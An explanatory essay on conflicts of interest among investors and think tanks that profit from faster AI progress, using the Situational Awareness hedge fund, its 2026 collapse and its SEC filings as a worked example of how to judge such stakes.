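# Conflicts of interest when investors profit from faster AI: how to judge AI hedge funds and think tanks

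## The hedge fund, the essay and the objection

A person has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as money, could distort a judgement that other people rely on, whether or not it does. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has one whenever she considers prescribing that company's drug, even if she prescribes it only to patients who need it. Some of the people who write influential forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), advise governments on it or fund research into its dangers also own assets that rise in value when AI advances quickly. They may know the subject better than anyone without a stake, but their readers still have to decide how far to trust them.

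A prominent case is Situational Awareness, a hedge fund in San Francisco. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started it in 2024 alongside an essay of the same name. The essay argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, may be a few years away. The fund makes money if investors come to share that view.

A hedge fund is a private fund for wealthy people and institutions. The law restricts it only lightly, so its managers can borrow, bet on falling prices and charge a share of the profits. A long position is a bet that a price will rise, usually made by buying the share. To take a short position, a fund borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. If the price rises instead, the fund loses money. Leverage means investing with borrowed money. If a fund with $100 of its own borrows $200 and buys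 $300 of shares, it makes 30% on its own money when the shares rise by 10%, and has nothing left when they fall by a third. Lenders usually act before losses get that large. According to the US Office of Financial Research's *Hedge Fund Monitor*, falling asset values can lead to margin calls, in which lenders demand more collateral, and a leveraged fund depends on its creditors' willingness to keep lending.

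### From OpenAI to the fund

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023, on a team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The two sides disagree about why, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. OpenAI's official reason was that he had leaked internal information. He says that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he sent to three outside researchers for comment, and that this was normal practice at the time. He says the real reason was a memo in which he called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and disputed many of his later claims.

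Two months after the firing, he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. His summary on a seminar page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He reasons by extending trend lines. Computing power grows by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year, and algorithms become more efficient at about the same rate. Together these make a tenfold gain each year, before counting the improvements that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out tasks. He argues that once AI systems can do AI research, they could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

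Many of the conclusions Aschenbrenner draws from this are warnings. He says that AI companies leave their secrets open to Chinese theft, that nobody yet knows how to control systems far smarter than their makers, and that a failure could be catastrophic. He argues that the United States and its allies must keep their lead, and he expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also predicts that trillions of dollars will go into chips, data centres and power supply before the end of the decade, and this prediction reads equally well as investment advice.

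He acted on it at once. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, made anchor investments, as did the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman became director of research. He is an AI forecaster with long ties to the AI safety field and had worked at Peter Thiel's investment firm Clarium Capital. The fund invested in companies that supply the AI build-out and bet against industries that might lag. In a podcast interview tied to the launch, which Goldman quotes, Aschenbrenner said, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x."

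### Growth, collapse and relaunch

The fund began with a little over $100 million. Goldman put its size at more than $1.5 billion in October 2025, after it gained 47% net of fees in the first half of that year. By June 2026 it managed more than $20 billion and had returned over 1,000% since launch, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

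In July 2026 the shares of memory-chip makers and data-centre companies fell steeply, and Aschenbrenner's fund lost 67%. According to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming*, which describes his later letter to investors, the fund started the month with long positions worth 1.6 times its capital and short positions worth another 1.0 times. Two of its large memory holdings dropped by 55% to 65%, while several of the software and outsourcing companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%. To illustrate with made-up averages, if the long positions fell by 30% and the shorted shares rose by 20%, the fund would lose $48 on the first and $20 on the second for each $100 of capital, which is close to its actual loss.

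The borrowing also meant that the fund could not wait. Banks asked for more collateral, the fund sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. Rival traders worked out what it owned and bet that it would have to sell, according to Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run. On 30 July Citadel, Ken Griffin's much larger hedge fund, took over most of the fund's $16 billion portfolio of listed shares at a discount of at least 10% to the market price (Reuters, *With Situational Awareness AI deal, Citadel's Griffin rides to the rescue again*). Several of those shares then recovered quickly. CoreWeave, a data-centre company, rose 47% in five trading days, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel's Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational's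 Distressed Book* (2026). Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors that "the responsibility was mine" and that they should have lost somewhat over half their money that month, not two-thirds.

Even so, investors who had been in the fund since January remained in profit for the year. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) shows that a gain of 439% in the first half turns 100 into 539, and a loss of 65% in the third quarter reduces that to about 189. Anyone who invested 100 at the end of June had 35 left.

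Published figures for the fund's size at its peak range from about $20 billion to $45 billion. The low figure dates from June, but some later articles kept using it. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, relaying the Financial Times in November, gives "more than $20bn" before the crisis. The Daily Upside gives $24 billion without explaining what that counts. The highest figure, $45 billion at the start of July, appears in cash.ch's *Margin Calls bei Situational Awareness*, a Bloomberg report in German. Roytburg describes the same sum as capital.

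The $40–45 billion most likely means investors' money plus accumulated gains, excluding borrowed money. Long and short positions together came to 2.6 times the fund's capital. If those positions had totalled $45 billion, the capital would have been about $17 billion, and a 67% loss would have left less than $6 billion, but reports agree that roughly $10 billion or more remained. (The same test rules out $20 billion as the capital at the start of July.) Delo's *Nemški genij pri UI izgubil 30 milijard dolarjev* (2026), a Slovenian article that draws on a New Yorker interview, gives about $40 billion under management and total market exposure of more than $100 billion, or about 2.6 times as much. The fit is not perfect, since a 67% loss on $45 billion leaves nearly $15 billion. Sources also disagree on the leverage. Roytburg, citing the Journal, reports that the fund borrowed three to four dollars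 for every dollar of capital. That may describe a later point in July, because a fund's leverage rises when losses shrink its capital but not its debts.

There is also confusion about the fund's stake in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. An article by Dina (2026), *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*, also carries a headline according to which the fund sold this stake at a 20% discount. The article itself describes an offer. Anthropic has to approve transfers of its privately held shares, so in the last days of July the fund approached a handful of existing shareholders, proposed the discount and gave them twelve hours. According to cash.ch, the fund gave up the idea of selling any private holdings once it had the Citadel deal, and Roytburg likewise reports that the Anthropic sale fell apart. In November Hedgeweek still counted an Anthropic stake of about $5 billion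 among the fund's assets. The headline is wrong, and the fund kept the stake. (Aschenbrenner has a personal tie to the company as well. Days after the Citadel deal he was due to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei.)

By the end of September the fund was buying shares in listed AI companies again, and most of those shares fell sharply in October. Reports of a "Situational Awareness 2.0" appeared in November. According to Hedgeweek, Aschenbrenner was talking to brokers and investors about using leverage again and raising new money in 2027, though neither plan was final. The staff had grown from eight in June to about thirty, and he was looking for a chief risk officer. Sen reports in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* that Aschenbrenner's November letter says short selling and borrowing could eventually resume at lower levels. Bloomberg's *Situational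 Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* quotes the letter's promise of a change in attitude: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." The US securities regulator has opened an inquiry into how the fund managed risk and what it told investors.

### The objection

When Aschenbrenner was still setting up the fund, Chana Messinger wrote that the idea made her nervous. Messinger belongs to effective altruism, a philosophy-driven movement with much influence in AI safety, and Aschenbrenner had co-founded its chapter at Columbia University. She described his project as a cross between a hedge fund and a think tank. That combination gives her objection its force, because the same person would profit from AI and tell others what to think about it.

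Her central argument is that a fund that invests in AI gains financially from more and faster AGI progress, so Aschenbrenner and his investors have an incentive to bring it about, even if that makes AI less safe. Citing Patrick Collison as an example, she added that the investors appeared to care more about economic and technological development than about the risks of AI, so they would probably press for speed rather than for slowing down for safety.

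This claim is about incentives and can be true even if no one acted badly. The remark about the investors is its least supported part, because Messinger reported an impression of them and did not document their views. The fund's director of research came from the AI safety field, which makes it hard to believe that the whole enterprise is indifferent to danger, though a director of research has less influence over a fund than its backers do.

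The objection also concerns China. Aschenbrenner wants democratic countries to stay ahead in AI, and Messinger presumed that the fund aimed both to support that lead and to profit from it. She thought this could feed a race when cooperation, which she considered the best outcome, might still be possible. She acknowledged that he wants a lead so that nobody has to race without regard for safety, and she thought the added risk would be low if better security at the AI companies were enough to preserve that lead. But his argument also calls for staying technologically ahead as Chinese research improves, and she worried that this brings back the danger of a race. Her view had softened between drafts. This part of the objection will do little to persuade someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of China, but the point about financial incentives holds whoever is right about China.

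Messinger also thought that a "healthy default skepticism" should apply to what people do and decide if they could acquire a lot of money or power, especially over the development of AGI, even before anything else is known against them. She listed this among thoughts she had not yet worked out. Her condition has since been largely met. A fund that started with about $100 million reached some $40 billion within two years, and even after its near-collapse it controls more than $10 billion. Power over AGI development is harder to show, and Messinger expected most of Aschenbrenner's impact to come from the influence of his ideas on governments, which he might have had without any fund.

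Messinger also conceded that Aschenbrenner had a good record on money, having given up OpenAI equity because he would not sign a non-disclosure agreement. She thought AI safety work could use a wider range of funders and that he might become one with his profits, although she had grown warier of plans to become a billionaire in order to save the world. Running the fund could also give him knowledge and connections that would improve his think-tank work and help others make better decisions. She allowed that he might be right about American leadership. She acknowledged that she had read only the parts of his essay most relevant to her concerns and could be quite wrong, and that some of those concerns came from disagreeing with him about AI rather than from his finances.

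Friends of Aschenbrenner explain the fund differently. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate of his, called it a "theory of change" when he spoke to Goldman. The phrase comes from charity work and means an account of how an activity is supposed to bring about the result one wants. In this account the fund buys credibility: financiers listen to a man who stakes his own money on his forecast, and a spokesperson says that Aschenbrenner has nearly all of his in the fund. There is some sign that it worked. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 and AI shares fell, a major technology fund reportedly held on to its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." (The story comes from Graham Duncan, who advises the fund and has invested in it.)

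This is a good reply to the charge that he does not believe what he writes. It is a much weaker reply to Messinger, who did not accuse him of insincerity. A person can sincerely expect AGI soon and bet heavily on it, and the bet can make it harder to judge fairly whether anyone should slow AGI down. Committing more of his wealth makes his forecast more convincing, but it also increases his stake in the outcome.

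How much weight to give Aschenbrenner's published views therefore depends on several narrower questions, which apply equally to an AI company, a venture capitalist, a think tank or a foundation funded by AI shares.

1. What does the person or organisation own, and how much of it can an outsider find out?
2. Which outcomes make those holdings more valuable? Faster AI progress may pay, but so may other things, and not every AI investment gains from every kind of progress.
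3. Can they do anything to change the pace of AI, or do they merely profit from it?
4. If they say that the profits will pay for safety work, how good is that defence?
5. What did they do earlier, when money and their stated principles pointed in different directions?
6. How should one read research by people with a stake in its conclusions?
7. Which rules and safeguards bind them, and who enforces these?
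8. After all that, how large a discount should their claims carry?

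## Finding out what an investor or think tank owns

No public record in the United States shows everything a hedge fund owns, and the records on think tanks are even less complete. An outsider has to combine several partial records. For a hedge fund, most of these records are forms that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, publishes online.

"The fund" usually means two separate entities, a partnership that holds the investors' money and a firm, called the adviser, that decides what to buy and collects fees for it. In this case, the partnership is Situational Awareness Partners LP and the adviser is Situational Awareness LP. Some forms describe the partnership and others describe the adviser.

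### Form 13F and the listed holdings

Form 13F is a quarterly list of holdings. An adviser that controls at least $100 million of the relevant securities at the end of any month in a year must file it within 45 days after each quarter, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel's *August 4 2026 SKRC Weekly* (2026). The relevant securities are mostly US-listed shares, exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share) and some options. The form omits private stakes, many foreign shares, short positions, most other derivatives, bonds and cash, according to the blogger kiankyars (2026), who reconstructed the fund from its public filings.

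Options cause most of the misreadings. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell one. As Arkolith's *Situational Awareness LP* explains, managers report an option at its notional value, which is the market value of the shares it covers, not the price they paid for it. Suppose a fund pays $6,000 for puts on 1,000 shares that trade at $100. It can lose at most $6,000, but the form shows $100,000. If the share price drops to $80, the figure on the form falls to $80,000 even though the bet has paid off.

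The table therefore separates the fund's shares from its options. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from kiankyars, those for March 2026 from Arkolith, and the June total from HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP*. The September figures are sums of the positions in Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026).

| Holdings on | Reported total ($bn) | Shares | Calls (notional) | Puts (notional) |
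|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 31 March 2025 | 1.01 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 30 June 2025 | 2.12 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 30 September 2025 | 4.14 | 2.24 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 31 December 2025 | 5.52 | 3.91 | 1.59 | 0.01 |
| 31 March 2026 | 13.68 | 3.86 | 1.36 | 8.46 |
| 30 June 2026 | 20.24 | 20.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.58 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 0 |

The fund's totals alone are misleading for the first half of 2026. Between December and March the total rose by 148%, but puts accounted for all of the growth and the fund's shareholdings shrank slightly. Between March and June the total rose by only 48%, while the shareholdings grew more than fivefold.

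The March puts also looked like a bet against AI, because they covered $2.0 billion of a semiconductor fund, $1.6 billion of Nvidia and $1.1 billion of the software and data-centre company Oracle. But the same filing listed $3.9 billion of shares, mostly in companies that supply AI with power, data centres and memory chips. A fund can buy puts to insure shares it plans to keep, or because it expects the big chip makers to do worse than the power suppliers. *New Situational Awareness LP 13F filing* (2026), a newsletter from Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker, included an analysis by the AI model Claude that treated the puts as a hedge.

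The form alone cannot settle this. It doesn't give the price at which a put pays out or the put's expiry date, and the fund may have been insuring private or foreign holdings that no list shows. The fund's later trades count against the pessimistic reading, though. In March it held puts on $584 million of shares in Micron, a memory-chip maker, and calls on $422 million. By the end of June it had no puts on any company and owned $5.6 billion of Micron shares, according to SentiSense's *Situational Awareness*.

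The holdings are also about 45 days old when the list comes out, and the list is not replaced until the next one is published. The list for 30 June remained the newest until 16 November, 139 days after the date it covered. It showed $20.2 billion of shares, although the fund had sold most of its listed portfolio to Citadel on 30 July. Websites that repackage the filings can add more delay. On 6 June 2026, MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Inc CORZ shares acquired by Situational Awareness LP* (2026) presented a position from the previous December as the fund's most recent, three weeks after the March list had come out.

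The latest filing, from November, lists nine positions. The largest shareholding, worth $441 million at the end of September, is 8.07 million shares of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. The share price then fell by 58% in October and by another 11% in the first half of November, according to Business Standard. The form doesn't show whether the fund kept its shares after September, but if it kept them all, the stake had shrunk to about $165 million by the time the filing became public.

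### Mistaking the list for the fund

The reported total in November was 92% lower than in the previous filing. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) correctly describes this as a fall in reported holdings. The summary of a German article, *13F-Filing* (Klotter, 2026), misreports it as a 92% loss in the fund's value in 2026. The fund was up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to the investor letter quoted in *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). It had sold most of the shares missing from the November filing to Citadel and used the money to repay its loans.

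The same mistake can make a fund look too small when the fund is doing well. HoldingsIntel labels the June total as assets under management, so a reader would conclude that Aschenbrenner managed $20.2 billion. Press reports put the fund at $40 billion to $45 billion at about that time.

Form ADV, the registration document that an investment adviser updates every year, allows a better estimate. It gives the gross assets of each private fund, meaning everything the fund owns before subtracting its debts. The March 2026 version listed gross assets of $9.28 billion, according to kiankyars, and HedgeFundsList's *Situational Awareness Partners LP*, which republishes such data, gives the same figure after rounding. The 13F total for the end of 2025 was $5.52 billion. If both figures describe the same date, as they probably do, about 40% of the gross assets did not appear in the 13F.

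The real gap was probably larger, because the $5.52 billion includes $1.6 billion of options at notional value. Shares alone made up 42% of gross assets, so between 40% and 58% of the assets were not visible, depending on what the options were worth.

The 13F has covered far less since the July collapse. Business Standard, citing CNBC, puts the remaining assets at around $10 billion, mostly private investments. The shares in the November filing amount to about 5% of that. Press reports about Aschenbrenner's Anthropic stake are now a better guide than his 13F to what he gains from AI progress.

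(These databases can also go out of date without any sign of it. TrueAdvisor's *Situational Awareness LP* gives the adviser's assets as $380 million, apparently from an early Form ADV.)

### Large stakes in single companies

Investors who acquire more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report it within days. They file Schedule 13D or, if they do not seek to influence control of the company, the shorter Schedule 13G. A 13D filer must also give its reasons for buying, the source of the money and its trades over the previous 60 days.

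Situational Awareness filed one on Core Scientific, which runs data centres and mines bitcoin. According to Core Scientific's *SCHEDULE 13D* (2025), the company's copy of the filing, the event that triggered it took place on 12 August 2025, and the fund filed a week later. By then it held 17.7 million shares, or 5.8% of the company, up from the 8.0 million in its 13F for the end of June, and it had done the latest buying between 18 July and 13 August. It gave as its reason that the shares were undervalued, as The Energy Mag's *AI Hedge Fund Situational Awareness Builds 5.8% Stake in Core Scientific* (2025) reports. An amendment in October showed that the fund had sold 1.6 million shares on 20 August and then bought many more from 9 September on, until it held 9.4%. The quarterly lists would have revealed neither the sale nor the dates. (Whether such a stake gives an investor any say over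 the pace of AI is a separate question.)

The 13D was also the first of the fund's own filings to show the July collapse. An amendment of 4 August 2026 put the stake at 8.1% on 15 July, under 5% on 3 August and 4.4% on 4 August, according to The Energy Mag's *Citadel Discloses Bigger Core Scientific Position After Situational’s $226 Million Sale* (2026). The fund's 13F for June still showed 26 million shares after its holding had fallen to 14 million. Now that its stake is below 5%, the fund no longer has to report its sales in 13D amendments.

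A percentage on these forms can include shares that the investor does not yet own. In June 2026 the fund reported a 19.9% stake in SharonAI, or 5.4 million shares, but it owned only 1.7 million of them. The rest came from warrants, which are rights to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price (Benzinga, *SharonAI Stock Soars After Former OpenAI Researcher's Fund Increases Stake To 19.9%*, 2026).

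These forms also help identify the people behind a company name. A 13D filer has to provide information about its general partners and whoever controls them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC staff issues guidance on disclosure obligations for activist fund structures*. The first Core Scientific filing named six reporting persons, including Aschenbrenner and Carl Shulman, the director of research. PortfolioSavvy lists the same 17.7 million shares beside each name, so adding up the lines would count a single block of shares six times. The 13F data can also lead to double counting. For March 2026, Blarkad's *Situational Awareness Partners LP* shows a filing by the partnership with the same $13.68 billion as the adviser's.

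### Who owns the adviser, and whose money it manages

Form ADV also names the adviser's owners and gives each one's stake as a range. According to kiankyars, Aschenbrenner owns between 50% and 75% of Situational Awareness LP, Shulman between 25% and 50%, and the chief operating officer between 5% and 10%. The adviser and people related to it owned about 4% of the fund. Only kiankyars reports these figures, so anyone relying on them should check the form.

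Four per cent of $9.28 billion is about $370 million. The 4% was worth at most that much, because gross assets include what the fund bought with borrowed money, and the owners are entitled only to what remains after debts. If debts had equalled a third of the assets, the 4% would have been worth about $250 million.

But the adviser's owners stand to gain from more than their own money in the fund. The adviser charges a percentage of assets and a share of profits, according to FINTRX's *Situational Awareness LP*. If it keeps 20% of the other investors' profits, which is a conventional rate, and a fund with $5 billion of capital gains 10%, the owners' 4% stake earns $20 million and the profit share brings in another $96 million. Someone who looked only at the 4% would miss most of the financial interest. This matters especially for Shulman, because readers may know him as an AI forecaster without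 knowing that he owns at least a quarter of a hedge fund firm.

No public form can confirm the spokesperson's claim that Aschenbrenner has nearly all his money in the fund, because private citizens do not have to publish their wealth. Goldman writes in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (2026) that the same spokesperson described the fund's investors as West Coast founders, family offices, institutions and endowments. The forms do not name these investors either.

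Form D, which issuers file when they sell securities privately, shows how much money a fund has raised. By March 2026 the main fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors, up from $998 million from 65 investors six months earlier. Its gross assets were more than five times as high because they include gains and borrowing, which Form D does not show. The form also doesn't name the investors. Outsiders know that the Collison brothers, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross are backers because Aschenbrenner chose to name them. If another backer advises a government or pays for AI research, the public may never learn of the connection from these filings.

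### Think tanks and their donors

Most US think tanks are tax-exempt non-profits, which file a public Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service every year. The form lists the organisation's income and spending, the grants it makes, and the pay of its directors and best-paid staff. Situational Awareness is a business, so it doesn't file a Form 990, even if it produces research and advice.

The main gap in the public record is the names of donors. A think tank that is a public charity must report large donors to the tax authority, but it can remove their names from the public copy. Some advocacy groups with a different tax status do not have to name them even to the tax authority. Private foundations, however, which are typically funded by one family or company, must publish the names of their large donors and list their own investments.

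Foundations and charities list the grants they make in their tax returns, so searching those returns for a think tank's name will turn up some of its funders. If a funder is a private foundation, its return also lists its investments, which show whether its wealth depends on AI shares. This method doesn't identify donors who give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. The charity reports the grant as its own and doesn't name the donor. Individuals who give directly leave no public record, and a project inside a larger charity has no return of its own.

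Many think tanks publish donor lists voluntarily, and the good lists give amounts, dates and purposes. Others leave out donors below a minimum amount, report only wide ranges, or include a line for anonymous gifts. A think tank that lists no AI company may still depend on AI money, because a founder or early investor can give privately. Free computing power or access to unreleased models may be worth a great deal to a research group but not appear among the donations.

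Staff shareholdings are harder to find than donors. Form 990 covers what the organisation pays people, not what they own. For a researcher who earns $150,000 at a think tank and kept $2 million of shares from an earlier job at an AI company, the form may show the salary, if it is among the highest, but not the shares. The organisation also has to state whether it has a conflict-of-interest policy and whether its leaders must declare their interests each year. It does not have to publish those declarations, so an outsider who sees a "yes" on the form learns only that someone at the organisation may know about such holdings.

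A Form 990 also comes out later than a 13F. An organisation whose financial year ends in December has until the following May to file, and can extend the deadline to November. A gift from January 2025 may therefore not appear until November 2026.

### A checklist

- Look up the adviser and the fund separately, and note the date of the holdings as well as the date of the filing.
- Count shares and options separately. Do not treat the notional value of an option as money at stake, or a put as a forecast.
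- Compare the listed holdings with the gross assets on Form ADV to see how much is missing.
- Find out who owns the adviser, because its owners also collect the fees.
- For a think tank, read Form 990 and the donor list, search its funders' returns, and find out where the funders' own wealth comes from.
- Ask authors whether they hold shares, options or fund interests, including any from former employers. Silence does not prove that they do, but it leaves the question open.
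- Ask the same about spouses, partners and current employers. Aschenbrenner's personal tie to Anthropic, through Avital Balwit, became known from the press, and none of these forms would have revealed it.

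## Working out which outcomes pay

Once an outsider has a rough list of what someone owns, they can work out what would raise or lower the value of each item. Someone who owns Micron shares wants heavy spending on memory chips, whoever builds the best AI model. Someone who has shorted Adobe wants AI to take business from design software. The table shows five ways the next few years could go and the likely effect of each on three types of asset. "Unclear" means there are good reasons to expect either a gain or a loss.

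| Outcome | Chips, power and data centres | Equity in AI companies | Shorts on firms that AI may displace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress without accidents | Gain, unless new models need much less computing power | Gain for the sector, unclear for any one company | Gain |
| Delay by regulation | Loss | Unclear: slower growth, but lower spending and fewer new rivals | Loss |
| International pause | Loss, probably the largest | Probably a loss, though existing models still earn money | Loss |
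| Visible accident, then a crackdown | Loss | Loss for the company responsible, unclear for its rivals | Unclear: the firms face less competition from AI, but the whole market may fall |
| AI shares fall while research continues | Loss | Loss on paper | Unclear |

An investor that holds all three types of asset, as Situational Awareness did before July 2026, gains on all of them if AI progresses quickly and loses on most of them if progress is delayed.

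The least obvious case is whether AI companies gain or lose from regulation. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, argues in the L.A. Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are now big enough to encourage regulation and control its form, which would let them keep competitors out. If he is right, shareholders in either company could profit from rules that hurt Nvidia's shareholders. An AI company that calls for regulation therefore isn't necessarily speaking against its own interest.

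The last row describes what happened in July. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* notes that the build-out of chips and data centres was going ahead as Aschenbrenner had predicted. But investors had begun to doubt that it would earn enough to justify its cost, and both his long and his short positions lost money. An investor can be right about the pace of AI and still lose most of a fund, because share prices depend on what other investors expect. Anyone with such holdings therefore has a financial interest both in AI advancing quickly and in persuading others that it will.

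### How shares moved on calls for a slowdown

Share prices from September 2026 allow a rough check of the table. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to slow down in making AI models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. The following Monday, the main index of US chip shares fell by 5.9% and Nvidia by 3.4%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). The software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose by between 4% and 7.4%. The likely reason, according to International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*, is that slower progress would leave established software firms less exposed to competition from AI. Both moves match the table, since an investor who had bought chip makers and shorted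 software would have lost on both.

Companies that buy chips did better than companies that sell them. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Alphabet rose by almost 2% that morning, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%. Luria told her that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had. Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell.

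Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in September. The nearest substitute was SoftBank, a Japanese group that owns part of OpenAI, and its shares fell by 11%. But SoftBank also owns many other assets, and Altman had ruled out a stock market listing for OpenAI that year, which is bad news for a shareholder regardless of the pace of research.

Other things could explain part of the fall. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% that day for the first time since 2023, and oil cost more than $105 a barrel. KC Rajkumar, an analyst cited in *KI-Aktien wie Micron, NVIDIA, AMD und Co. erholen sich*, blamed interest rates and geopolitics and found no cancelled orders anywhere in the chip supply chain. He also noted that Amodei had not asked anyone to build less hardware. Interest rates and geopolitics may account for much of the drop in chip shares, but they don't explain why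 software shares rose the same day. Cybersecurity companies, which stand to gain from fear of AI attacks, rose 12% to 14%, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). Which shares rose and which fell is better evidence about the slowdown than the size of the fall.

The effect did not last. Mint's *Chip stocks surge* reports that by Thursday, Intel shares had reached their highest price in more than two months and AMD was up for a fourth straight day. Investors apparently decided that the companies would keep buying chips. Luria himself doubted that anyone was slowing down, because no company had announced a moratorium on training.

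Fear of regulation caused larger falls. On 5 November, two days after Democrats won control of Congress, the chip index fell by more than 12% and Nvidia by more than 9%, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months on fears of AI* (2026). CoreWeave lost almost 10%, and GE Vernova, which makes equipment for power stations, lost 7.5%. Many voters oppose data centres, and investors were worried about limits on building them. In CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*, analysts at the bank UBS estimate that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity planned for 2028 at risk. The big cloud companies rose the day before on hopes of lower spending and then fell with everything else, so it is unclear whether such limits would help or hurt them.

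A market reaction to a company's own decision to hold back is much harder to find. Chip shares dropped on 28 September, when the press reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, but NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery* attributes the drop to investors selling after a strong week. The evidence on good news for AI is just as weak. Around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September, Oracle, which has a contract of about $300 billion to supply OpenAI with computing power, gained more than 8%, and Nvidia gained almost 3%. iProUP's *GPT-6 Astra de OpenAI sacudió Wall Street* notes that company results and economic data also moved technology shares on those days.

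Ordinary financial worries cost investors more than any talk of a pause. The chip index lost 11.4% in one week of October because of inflation and doubts about AI spending (CNA's *US chip stocks rise after steepest weekly selloff in months*). Chip makers lost about $3.7 trillion in market value between 6 October and the start of November, before the election results were known (Hindustan Times' *Chip stocks rebound as Nvidia, AMD and Intel gain*). Shares in AI companies are exposed to the same worries. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, reached $115 on its first day, and had fallen below $83 a week later, on a day when CoreWeave fell by 9% (Head Topics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data*).

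### Investors in several rival labs

Some investors avoid guessing which AI company will win by backing rivals. About 90 investment firms have put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides*. They make up about 42% of OpenAI's investors and roughly a third of Anthropic's, and several also invested in xAI. One investor compared this to owning both Pepsi and Coke. Venture capital firms used to back one company in each market, partly because start-ups share secrets with their investors. Three experts on the industry called the overlap unusual or even unprecedented.

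Suppose one investor has $100 in company A, and another has $50 in A and $50 in its only rival, B. If A stops training new models for a year and loses 30% of its value to B, the first investor loses $30. The second loses $15 on A but makes $15 on B if B gains what A lost. If both companies slow down and each loses 20% of its value, each investor loses $20.

The second investor has no financial reason to care which company wins, but profits when the whole sector grows. Such an investor gains nothing when one company cuts corners on safety to overtake the other, and can accept a pause by one company more easily than an investor who backs only that company. The investor might even gain if the two companies agreed to spend less on competing. But many safety advocates want a slowdown that binds every company, and that would cost this investor as much as anyone.

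Some investors have backed only one of the two companies. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital have invested in OpenAI but not Anthropic, while Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst have invested in Anthropic but not OpenAI. Investors can also end up with shares in both by accident, as Madrona Ventures did when each company bought a start-up that Madrona had backed. Venture firms' stakes are often too small to give them much influence, which is one reason they no longer worry about conflicts between the companies they invest in.

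### Speed against risk

The table says nothing about safety. To see how money and safety can come apart, suppose an investor could choose between a world in which AI develops fast and one in which it develops slowly. (All the numbers here are made up for illustration.) Fast development triples her wealth with a probability of 95% and ends in catastrophe with a probability of 5%. Slow development multiplies her wealth by 1.5 with a probability of 99% and ends in catastrophe with a probability of 1%. If a catastrophe leaves her with nothing, her expected wealth, as a multiple of what she has now, is:

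- Fast: 0.95 × 3 = 2.85
- Slow: 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.49

Fast development is worth nearly twice as much to her, although it is five times as likely to end in catastrophe. With these returns, it would have the higher expected value at any risk of catastrophe below 50%.

This happens because she can lose no more than her stake, so the end of civilisation is no worse for her portfolio than a bankruptcy. If she starts with $10 million, choosing speed raises her expected wealth by about $13.7 million. If the catastrophe kills all eight billion people, the extra four percentage points of risk amount to 320 million expected deaths, which the calculation doesn't include. People who own no AI shares face the same danger and may get far less of the profit.

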